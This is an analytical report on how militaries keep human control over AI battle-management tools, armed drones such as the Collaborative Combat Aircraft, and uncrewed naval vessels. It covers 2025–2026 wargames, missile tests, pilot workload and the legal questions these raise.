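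| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, choose weapons and plan, in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No figure |

In the DASH 2 wargame, six companies and one team of Air Force programmers built tools that ranked the weapons available for each target. *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), by a DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the event, describes 45-minute runs in which crews attacked enemy territory. Crews could use aircraft, Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons. The tools' rankings often included reasons. The developers first watched crews work without the tools. In the final runs, crews using the tools competed against crews without them.

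Published estimates of the software's speed advantage in this one experiment range from 16 to 400 times. Ohlund gave the lower figure, the times in the table imply a factor of 120, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reached 400 by also counting the software's larger number of plans. All these figures measure how fast the software produces recommendations and exclude the time a person would need to check them.

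Checking matters because some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on Ohlund's team, told reporters in September 2025 that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor might not detect the target. That mistake is harder to notice than sending a tank on an air mission, because the officer has to know the weapon and remember the forecast.

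The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable and put the software's accuracy on a par with people's. It added that a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The two accounts are compatible if the people also made many mistakes. But the software makes far more mistakes in total. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70 per cent validity, about 90 of those 300 would be invalid. No crew can read 300 plans in the middle of a battle, so the crew depends on the software to rank the bad ones low.

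Two months later, DASH 3 produced the most favourable result so far. American, British and Canadian personnel and the software worked on the same kinds of problem, such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship adrift without power. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans made by people. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations.

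The gap is partly due to how hard the organisers made the test for the human participants. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that they had deliberately taken participants beyond their normal training and put them under time pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had received about 20 pages of briefing, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed, but under pressure people forgot or misremembered them. An experienced joint staff working with its usual data might have done much better than 48 per cent.

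The winning software's developers had also cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the algorithm could use. A tool in a real headquarters would have to work with data and guidance as they arrived. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, and the Air Force's account gives no such figure for the others.

Weather also makes it harder to treat DASH 3 as evidence that the faults in DASH 2 were fixed. General Claude's example of a bad plan had involved cloud, but the DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so human organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield during the exercise. The 97 per cent result therefore doesn't establish that the software had learned to keep infrared weapons out of cloud. The task was also different, so the rise from 70 to 97 per cent doesn't measure progress on a single test.

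Still, the conditions that lowered the human score are common in war. Junior staff often have to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, and a tool that retains all 20 pages would help them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which seems a sensible way to use them. But the published scores compare software with people working alone, so they don't measure how often an officer who starts from a machine's plan finds its errors.

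None of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force lists for making an executable plan. In May 2026 the Air Force began joining steps in an experiment called MASH (the "M" stands for "Multi"). One tool identified what was on the screen, a second matched weapons to it and a third wrote the plans. Each tool came from a different company, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between the tools. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team finished five or six tasks in the time that one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

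When tools are linked, an error in one can spoil the whole plan. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the plan, only about 73 per cent of plans are sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even at 97 per cent each, about one plan in eleven fails. Ohlund described the early trends from MASH as similar to previous successes, but he was referring to speed and the number of options, and the analysis was still under way.

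A later sprint put a Space Force member in charge of the crew and changed the rules of engagement mid-simulation. This is a valuable test because new rules can forbid a plan that was lawful an hour earlier. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the experiment worked well but does not give the share of plans that were viable or the number that broke the new rules.

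### Tools in the cockpit

Aircrew have even less time than battle managers to read an explanation, so it matters a great deal whether a cockpit tool informs them, recommends something or acts by itself.

The AI tool with the strongest claim to have worked in combat only provides information. On the first day of the 2026 Iran war, specialists at Air Force Special Operations Command found that Reaper drones and other aircraft were flying into danger that American intelligence already knew about. The warnings were in Top Secret reports that crews couldn't receive until someone had reduced them to a lower classification, which took 20 to 30 minutes by hand. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of the command, told senators in May that nine crew members used AI "bots" to do it in two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 240 miles per hour covers 80 miles in 20 minutes, so under the old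 process a crew could easily pass a missile site before the warning arrived.

Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", but *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) gives no number. The claim is plausible, but it rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the tool. The tool releases secret information while people watch "on the loop" instead of handling each item, but it does not choose targets or fire weapons. If it left out a threat, the crew might mistake a blank area on the display for safe airspace.

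A European system goes further. In flights in May and June 2025, Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, took control of a Swedish Gripen E fighter. According to Saab, which makes the Gripen, Centaur flew the manoeuvres of a long-range air battle and cued the pilot to fire. Having the software fly the aircraft but only recommend the shot is sensible, though how it positions the aircraft also influences the pilot's decision to fire. Once the software has brought the aircraft into a perfect firing position, the pilot has a few seconds to decide, using a picture of the battle that the pilot did not put together.

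American researchers have let AI fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights with safety pilots aboard and no live weapons. Pilots do not always accept such help. The War Zone reports that in an earlier American trial of cockpit assistants, one pilot switched the assistant off before it could do anything because he was convinced it would endanger him. The off switch gave him real control, but using it meant he got no help from the assistant, whether or not it was any good.

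### The argument over agents

By 2026 the Air Force was discussing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves and use other software to do so. A DASH tool only gives the battle manager a list, while an agent could also reserve the tanker, message the squadron and amend the tasking order. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), getting leaders and operators comfortable with this will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

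Supporters argue mainly from speed and numbers. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who previously ran the Air Force's purchases of command-and-control systems, told a panel that he wanted "high trust human machine teams" whose speed, adaptability and lethality would grow exponentially, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript, *AI Autonomy in the Fight*. In July 2026, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A while in office, favoured machines over human operators, as Stassis (2026) reported in *‘Let the AI do it’*. But Kendall thinks trust between operators and uncrewed wingmen has to be built, and he considers simulations and exercises the key to building it.

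Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons against drones, would go furthest in reducing human control. In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), he describes people who start in the decision loop and eventually move outside it, where they only start the system. He argues that drones attack in masses and leave seconds to respond, and that a base that fires a scarce interceptor at each one will run out. Other members of his panel added that enemies may field fast and reckless agents with less oversight. Hiatt's company stands to gain from this argument, but it is reasonable for drones over a base, where the targets are uncrewed and delay is dangerous. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, where staff have days to decide and there may be people inside.

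Doubts about AI advisers often come from the people who have run the experiments. General Claude expects to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future, because somebody has to find the plans that won't work. He blamed the faults partly on the two-week deadline and thought longer development would reduce them, so he doubts current tools more than AI itself. Officers and industry experts at a 2025 conference also stressed how much data, technical equipment and skilled labour AI needs before it works at all, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

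Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. He saw this as a reason to want the software, since it suggested options he would never have considered. But the same lack of training means that he'd struggle to recognise a bad suggestion about a satellite or a destroyer, and better software won't remove that problem.

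Use of AI has grown faster than training in it. In 2025 a senior Pentagon official said that fewer than 50,000 of its 3 million staff used AI at work. By mid-2026 the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026) in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. The Air Force's most senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, promised basic AI training for every airman, but Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish when it would start (*CMSAF*). Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that the research organisation RAND wants the service to go beyond the basics and treat AI skill in critical jobs as a matter of readiness for war. RAND proposes short certificates that people can add to over a career.

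The Air Force's AI doctrine is general. The U.S. Air Force's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* presents it as guidance on both the promise and the risks of AI across the service's missions. An AI agent needs much more specific limits. Someone has to decide whether it may only read the tasking order, may draft a change, or may send that change to a squadron without asking.

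Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts DASH, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". His rule would forbid the arrangement Hiatt hopes for, but it doesn't limit how much an agent may do before the final decision. Ohlund wants computers to work through every possible combination of forces so that a general receives the best "menu of decisions". A general who chooses from that menu makes the final decision but may never learn which options the software left out.

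## Which decisions do armed uncrewed aircraft make themselves?

People on the ground control the armed drones with the longest combat record. Once an attack is approved, they fly the drone to the area, confirm the target and fire. Software will do much of this on the armed drones that the US Air Force ordered in June 2026.

A pilot and a sensor operator control the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone made by the American company General Atomics, from a ground station that may be thousands of miles away. The pilot steers the aircraft and releases its weapons, while the sensor operator points the camera and holds a laser on the target. An autopilot can keep the Reaper on course between waypoints, but it plays no part in choosing what to attack. The Royal Air Force's Protector, a newer aircraft in the same family, can take off and land by itself, but its crew still releases each weapon.

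The crew keeps some control even after firing. A laser-guided Hellfire missile follows the laser spot, so if a child walks towards the target, the sensor operator can move the spot to empty ground, as long as the missile still has time to turn. These aircraft have killed civilians even though people control every shot, but that control means investigators have an identifiable crew to question.

Remote piloting depends on a constant radio link. A signal relayed by a satellite 22,000 miles up takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, so at least half a second passes between an event and the moment the crew's response reaches the aircraft, not counting the time needed to process the video. This delay hardly matters when a drone is circling slowly over a road, but it could cause the aircraft to lose a dogfight. If the link fails, the Reaper flies a route the crew loaded beforehand and waits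 for contact. Remote piloting also takes two people per aircraft, which is a poor ratio for an air force that wants hundreds more aircraft.

### The layers of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is the US Air Force's programme for armed uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. A fighter pilot gives the drone a task, such as patrolling an area or attacking a particular aircraft, and the drone's software steers it and works out how to do the task. The two designs in production are Anduril's FQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance.

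Flight control software makes the lowest-level decisions, moving the control surfaces and adjusting the engine to keep the aircraft stable and on course. Mistakes at this level can destroy the aircraft, whatever its orders. In April 2026, a Vengeance prototype crashed in California shortly after take-off, and test flights resumed about six weeks later with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

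The mission autonomy software sits above the flight controls and chooses the tactics, including which route to take, how to approach an enemy aircraft and where to fly in relation to the other drones. The Air Force buys it under a separate contract. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this approach "software sold separately". In February 2026, for example, a Vengeance prototype flew its first semi-autonomous mission with software from another company, Collins Aerospace, connected to General Atomics' own flight controls, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). Every supplier has to follow a government-owned standard for connecting the components, according to Airforce Technology, so the Air Force can replace one company's software with another's.

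Anduril, Shield AI and Collins are competing to supply the mission autonomy software for the first CCAs, and the Air Force expects to make its final choice in summer 2027. It ordered the aircraft about a year before it will know which software will choose their tactics. Buying the software and aircraft separately makes commercial sense, because the Air Force needn't reject a good aircraft over a bad program, but it complicates testing. A successful missile shot with Anduril's software is weak evidence about how the same aircraft would behave with Shield AI's. The Air Force also wants software that it can update easily and often, and each update could change the tactics that pilots have learned to expect.

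The remaining layers, a datalink and a pilot interface, connect the drone to a person. The datalink carries orders to the drone and information back to the pilot. In an earlier trial, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat stealth fighter, directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, through essentially a tablet-like system, according to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities*. In a later test with the same types of aircraft, the pilot used a tablet interface to adjust waypoints and to order patrols and attacks on airborne threats, according to EDR Magazine's *GA-ASI and USAF demonstrate manned-unmanned teaming with F-22 and MQ-20*. The pilot sees the drone's situation only as the interface presents it, so its designers also influence the pilot's decisions.

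### From the pilot's order to the missile

The clearest public example of an engagement is the first missile shot by an American CCA, which the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive's account. A Fury took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the Fury then fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that can hit aircraft too far away for a pilot to see.

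In a real fight, a person would choose the target, and the software would decide how and exactly when to attack it. The software would have to pick a course, speed and height that brought the target within range without exposing the drone too early, and then judge when the missile had a good enough chance of hitting. To fire, it gives the missile the target's position and releases it. The missile, an AIM-120, flies towards where the target should be, using any updates it receives, and switches on its own small radar to find the target in the last stretch.

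In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force says that the decision to release any weapon from a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) rests "exclusively" with a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapons, said that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

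Those statements are easy to reconcile if the pilot picks one enemy aircraft and the software only decides when to attack, but harder if the parameters are broad. An order to attack a single tracked aircraft, or the four fighters in one formation, would keep the CCA within the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. An order to attack any hostile fighter that enters a block of airspace in the next ten minutes would make it an autonomous weapon, like Horowitz's bomber-hunting jet. An official could describe either order as a human decision to use force. The Air Force calls the CCA semi-autonomous, but it has not disclosed which parameters a pilot will be able to set.

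Even the narrowest order can go wrong. Suppose a pilot orders an attack on one track, and the drone spends a minute getting into position. A target flying at 600 miles per hour covers ten miles in that time and may cross another aircraft's path. If the software swaps the two aircraft's labels, as software on a warship can, the drone will keep following the original label, which is now attached to the other aircraft.

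The Air Force has not said how much of the identification the drone will do with its own sensors, how long an order to attack stays valid, whether the drone must check with the pilot again if its track of the target becomes doubtful, or how late the pilot can cancel. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the rules could exploit them. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase "human operator" how much the operator will know when giving the order.

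### When the link drops

Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, expects these drones to fly "right at the leading edge of combat". An enemy is also most likely to jam their datalinks there. Their exact price is secret, but the Air Force says it is meeting its goal of about a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, or roughly $30 million each. Because the drones are cheaper and carry no pilot, a commander can send them to places where an F-35 would not go.

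If an enemy jams the link, nobody can keep command of the drone "at all times", and the Air Force's announcement of the July shot doesn't explain what the drone would do next. It could fly home, as a Reaper does, which would protect human control but let an enemy with a good jammer drive CCAs away. It could also continue with work that needs no weapon, such as scouting, or finish an attack that the pilot had already ordered.

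It is hard to decide whether a drone that loses communications should finish an attack it has already been ordered to make. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012, required that an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that loses communications should not select new targets by itself. This allowed it to attack a target an operator had already selected. Continuing the attack is sensible if the drone is seconds from firing at a fighter that is closing on the pilot commanding it. It is much less sensible if several minutes have passed and the pilot now knows that the contact is friendly but cannot tell the drone. Having attack orders expire after a short time would prevent much of this problem, but the drone would lose some chances to fire.

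### From dogfights to missile tests

In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, the first such contest between real aircraft. The two passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won. Its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which suggests how often the behaviour of such an aircraft can change.

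A dogfight is mainly a test of flying, because each side can see the other and already knows it is the enemy. CCAs will mostly fight at longer range, where the software must first identify distant contacts from patchy sensor data. DARPA moved on to that problem with its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which aims at battles between several aircraft beyond visual range. By November 2026 the X-62A had also used AI and an infrared search pod to intercept a T-38 jet playing the enemy, according to a headline that accompanies Rogoway's article. Intercepting one known opponent is much easier than telling enemies from airliners in a crowded sky.

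Tests of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) have given the pilot and the weapon separate tasks. In February 2026, The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) described a test in which an F-22 pilot sent the older MQ-20 drone on patrols and simulated attacks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) reported that in July a CCA unit operated from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, outside the usual test setting, and flew with crewed aircraft. Fighters flew beside both CCA designs that summer without controlling them.

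An F-22 pilot directed a Fury for the first time in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical orders and the drone's software carried them out, including simulated combat tasks. The first missile shot had taken place nearly three months earlier, so whoever ordered it was not a fighter pilot flying beside the drone. The October flight showed that the link and the software work, but because it involved only one drone, it gives little evidence of how a pilot would cope with several drones under attack.

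The Vengeance fired its first missile in November over the China Lake range in California (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Like the Fury, it fired at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Firing at a target that exists only as data is a fair test of whether an order gets through and whether the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but it cannot show whether the drone would recognise a real aircraft.

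Emerald Flag, a large exercise with crewed forces, should be a harder test for the CCAs. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that they would take part. One purpose was to advance the autonomy software, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* later described four CCAs taking part in their largest evaluations to date. The Air Force has not published how often pilots gave an order they later regretted or how often a drone did something its pilot didn't expect, which would be the most useful results for judging human control.

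### Australia, Turkey and China

Turkey and Australia fired missiles from comparable drones before the United States did, and both hit something real.

| Date | Aircraft | Missile | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Kizilelma (Turkey) | Gökdoğan | Target drone | Shot down |
| December 2025 | MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | AIM-120 | Phoenix jet-powered target drone | Hit |
| July 2026 | Fury (US) | AIM-120 | Digital | Missile fired from under the wing |
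| November 2026 | Vengeance (US) | AIM-120 | Digital | Missile fired from an internal bay |

The Australian test is more informative about human control. It used the MQ-28, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia with the country's air force. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data with the MQ-28 and an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft. The MQ-28 moved into position by itself. An operator aboard the Wedgetail, who was responsible for the drone throughout the engagement, then authorised it to fire.

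In that test, the crew of one aircraft identified the target and a person in another, a radar aircraft, approved the shot. That person didn't have to fly a fighter while deciding, and had colleagues at nearby consoles. A radar aircraft is therefore a better place to make the decision than a single-seat cockpit, but relying on it adds another link for an enemy to jam, and it is a large and valuable target. TWZ reported that the MQ-28 also flew with an American F-15EX fighter during the 2026 Valiant Shield exercise in the Pacific.

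Kizilelma, from the Turkish company Baykar, is a jet designed partly to fly from ships with short decks. It launched two missiles in tests, one at a physical target drone, according to Trevithick's account of the Fury shot. Public descriptions of the Turkish test focus on the Turkish-made radar and missile and give much less detail about who ordered the attack. The test therefore shows more than the American shots do about the aircraft as a weapon, but less about how people control it.

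China has displayed several aircraft of this kind but explained very little about them. Its armed forces paraded jet-sized combat drones through Beijing in September 2025, and official video later that year showed the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with a J-20 fighter. Many analysts expect the second crew member in the two-seat version of the J-20 to direct drones. The parade and video showed only the aircraft themselves, and outsiders don't know whether a Chinese pilot would have to approve each shot.

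### How many drones can one pilot command?

The American programme is growing quickly. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics contracts for a combined total of at least 150 collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) by the end of the decade. In September the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, set a goal of 500 by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). This was more than previously planned, and the service also wants 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026). The Air Force eventually aims to have about 1,000 CCAs of various types.

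The number of people who will command them is much less certain. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, planned for at least two CCAs per fighter and called the planning figure "somewhat arbitrary", according to Janes' *Aiming high*. Later proposals range from three to eight per fighter. If all 500 flew at once, they would need about 167 pilots at three drones each, or 63 at eight.

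Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior military officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, doubts that pilots could cope with the drones at present. At a conference on 1 December 2026, he said the mental load already overwhelms operators and warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that other Air Force officials have raised similar worries, and that the Navy and Marine Corps face the same problem with their own drones.

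Workload is the biggest threat to human control of these aircraft, because an overloaded pilot can keep full authority over every shot and still have no time to use it well. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

Number of drones = N / I + 1

A pilot can handle N / I + 1 drones, where N is the time a drone can work without attention and I is the time the pilot needs to deal with it. In an invented example, a pilot needs 15 seconds to assess a drone's situation and give a sound order. On a quiet patrol, each drone can then work alone for 105 seconds, so the pilot can handle 105 / 15 + 1 = 8. In a fight, each drone needs a new decision after 30 seconds, so the pilot can handle only 30 / 15 + 1 = 3. Even three is too many, because the formula leaves no time for the pilot to fly a fighter, talk to anyone or avoid a missile.

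A pilot can control more drones at once only if the pilot spends less time on each decision or each drone can go longer without needing a decision.

Cropsey mainly wants to speed up decisions by making them simpler. He compared the ideal system to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use, and said that if the choice isn't largely intuitive to the person in the fight, the designers haven't finished their work. Better displays do help, since a pilot who can find the right button in one second instead of five has four more seconds to think. But most mistakes on a phone are easy to undo, and mistakes with weapons often aren't. A cockpit display that reduces a doubtful contact to a red symbol saves time by removing the doubt that might have made the pilot hesitate. The British Intelligent Ship trials hinted at the same trade-off between speed and understanding.

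Pilots can also make fewer decisions by giving broader orders. A pilot who tells a drone to patrol an area and attack any enemy fighters that appear makes one decision instead of several. The F-22 pilot in the MQ-20 test already ordered both patrols and attacks, though only in simulation. If patrol orders come to include permission to fire, pilots under pressure will have a strong reason to use them, and the software will choose the targets. The CCA would then have become an autonomous weapon because of its pilots' workload, without any announced change of policy. It is hard to imagine one pilot controlling eight drones in a real battle without such orders.

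The services also want Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps operators to be able to pass control of a drone to one another in flight. This could relieve an overloaded pilot, but during the handover each person may think the other is watching. An investigator would need a precise record of who held control when the drone fired.

Cropsey's second remedy, which Kendall also favours, is to make the mistakes in simulation, before anyone's life depends on the result. Simulation is by far the cheapest way to find out how many drones a pilot can manage, but only if the organisers measure mistakes as well as speed and trust. They could test the same pilots with two, three, five and eight drones, include an airliner or a friendly fighter among the targets that the software recommends, and count how often the pilots order an attack on it. If the count rises sharply between three drones and five, the Air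 Force would have good grounds for a limit of three, even if the datalink can support more.

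## How do navies command armed uncrewed vessels, and what is their legal status?

An uncrewed vessel may stay at sea for weeks, whereas a combat jet lands after a few hours. The Arctic Hunter, a proposed British submarine-hunting vessel based on a fishing trawler, would have an endurance of 60 days (Newdick, 2026, *Fishing Trawler Adapted Into Arctic Hunter Drone Ship*). On a mission that long, the operator who receives an alarm is unlikely to be the person who gave the vessel its orders, and the rules of engagement may have changed since.

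Communication is also harder, because a vessel beyond the horizon needs a satellite or a relay aircraft to reach its operators, and an enemy can locate it when it transmits. A vessel in hiding can still receive orders, so commanders can broadcast to it without getting a reply, as navies have long done with submarines. This works well for an order to hold fire but poorly for an order to attack, because the commander can't see what the vessel's sensors detect.

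Communication is harder under water, because radio waves barely penetrate the sea. Sound travels well, at about 1.5 kilometres per second, but a message sent by sound takes 20 seconds to cover 30 kilometres, carries little data and may be overheard. Britain plans an extra-large uncrewed submarine, the Type 93, to help crewed submarines "seek and destroy" enemy submarines, according to the UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*. If a person must approve each torpedo launch, the Type 93 will have to come near the surface to request approval or stay close to a crewed submarine.

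An enemy can also board an uncrewed vessel or tow it away. In August 2022 an Iranian ship towed an unarmed American Saildrone in the Persian Gulf, and released it after a US Navy patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. If the vessel had carried missiles, its captors could have taken them. A warship's captain can use force to protect the crew. With no crew aboard, a distant commander would have to decide whether protecting the equipment and its secrets justified killing the boarding party.

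### Who steers and who fires

Navies usually let armed uncrewed vessels navigate by themselves while a crew ashore or on another ship controls the weapons. Forces News reported an early British trial in which the frigate HMS Argyll sent orders to a small boat up to 10 miles away. The boat could carry out basic missions by itself, but the trials team operated its weapon station. Sailors stayed aboard the boat for safety.

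The same vessel can switch between kinds of control. The Royal Navy (2024) tested one boat both on a pre-programmed course and under the control of a Royal Marine at a console aboard a ship. The UK Defence Journal reported that in 2025 operators aboard a ship moored in Portsmouth steered five 7.2-metre Rattler boats around HMS Tyne off Scotland, more than 500 miles away. Their portable laptop set-up works from fixed or mobile sites, according to the Royal Navy (2025).

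A control room ashore has steady power and space for more staff, including lawyers, but depends on a long communications link to the uncrewed vessel. A nearby warship has a shorter link that is harder to jam, but its crew may have to make decisions for the uncrewed vessel while fighting off an attack on their own ship.

Operators have more time to supervise a vessel's navigation than an aircraft's flight. A freighter ten nautical miles away and approaching at 15 knots takes 40 minutes to arrive, so one person can watch several slow vessels on a quiet sea. In a battle, one person would be able to supervise fewer vessels, as with uncrewed jets.

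Dividing the work this way keeps a person in charge of a gun or a missile. It doesn't work for a boat full of explosives, because steering the boat into a ship is itself the attack.

### Ukraine's boats in the Black Sea

Ukraine's sea drones have the most extensive combat record of any armed uncrewed vessels. The best known, the Magura V5, is a low speedboat about 5.5 metres long that carries an explosive charge. Operators ashore steered it over a satellite link, using video from its camera. An autopilot could follow waypoints on the long approach, but a person picked out the target ship and drove the boat into it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the Magura is therefore a remotely controlled weapon rather than an autonomous one.

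Ukrainian Magura V5 sea drones destroyed the Russian patrol ship Sergey Kotov in March 2024. By early 2026, Ukraine claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 30 per cent of the Russian Black Sea Fleet's combat assets (*Professor Peter Lee writes for the Conversation*). Sea drones did only part of that damage. Anti-ship missiles sank the cruiser Moskva in 2022, although Lee credits sea drones. Most of the public evidence consists of videos that Ukraine's own services chose to release, which seldom show failures, so outsiders can't work out how often the boats lost their link or hit the wrong target.

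The satellite link to Ukraine's uncrewed boats was a weakness from the start. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage from Starlink, his company's satellite network, to Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet. A private supplier could therefore decide whether Ukraine's operators were able to control their boats near that port.

Ukraine has since automated more. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported on new versions of another boat, the Sea Baby, with a stabilised machine gun, AI-assisted targeting to tell friend from foe, and self-destruct systems to prevent capture. Operators still controlled the boats remotely from screens in a van. Software that labels a vessel as an enemy is an AI adviser, and an operator looking at a shaky night-time picture has little to check that label against. Such software was also easier to use safely in the Black Sea, where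 few civilian ships sail close to Russian warships, than it would be in a busy strait, where it would have to rule out many more innocent vessels.

### The American accidents and the 30-vessel order

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 involved only the movement of drone boats. In June, an American drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued. In July, during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the sea. Nobody was reported seriously hurt.

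Reuters reported that a mix of software failures and human error caused both accidents. The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The US Air Force runs the same risk because it buys its jets and their mission autonomy software separately. Neither accident involved a weapon or a mistaken target, but a boat that accelerates without an order would be far more dangerous with explosives aboard.

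The US Navy's plans for larger vessels have changed repeatedly. Until 2025 it intended to buy separate large and medium types, while Congress worried that their engines might not survive an ocean crossing and that their autonomy might not be mature enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*. Engine reliability matters to human control because no engineer is aboard to fix a fault, and a drifting vessel is easy to capture. The Navy merged the two types into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, then cancelled it in favour of a "marketplace" of medium vessels, as Defense Daily's *Navy Changes MUSV Plans Again* reported.

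In September 2026, after tests at sea, the Navy chose three firms to build 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels: Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, whose boat had been in the 2025 collision (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026). *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) gives a price of about $40 million each, or roughly $1.2 billion for the order. The Navy has persistently struggled with larger uncrewed fleets, according to *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026). The first vessels should be operational in the 2027 financial year (Shephard Media, *US Navy to acquire and test uncrewed surface vessel prototypes*). A drone boat left on a first deployment in October 2026 (Seck, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*, 2026).

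The medium vessels' modular design lets the Navy change what they carry. In 2021 it showed that one could launch a large missile when the Ranger, an experimental vessel, fired an SM-6 from a container on its deck. Modularity complicates oversight because the same hull could carry sensors one month and missiles the next, and an assessment of the unarmed version would be of little use in judging the armed one.

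Draft language in Congress for the 2026 defence bill would have blocked early contracts for the first Modular Attack Surface Craft unless the Navy committed to building them without facilities for a crew, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built With No Crew Option* (2025). Leaving out bunks and a galley saves money and space. But a vessel with room for a few sailors lets its commander rely on people aboard when the communications link is poor, and it would be easier to argue that such a vessel is legally a warship.

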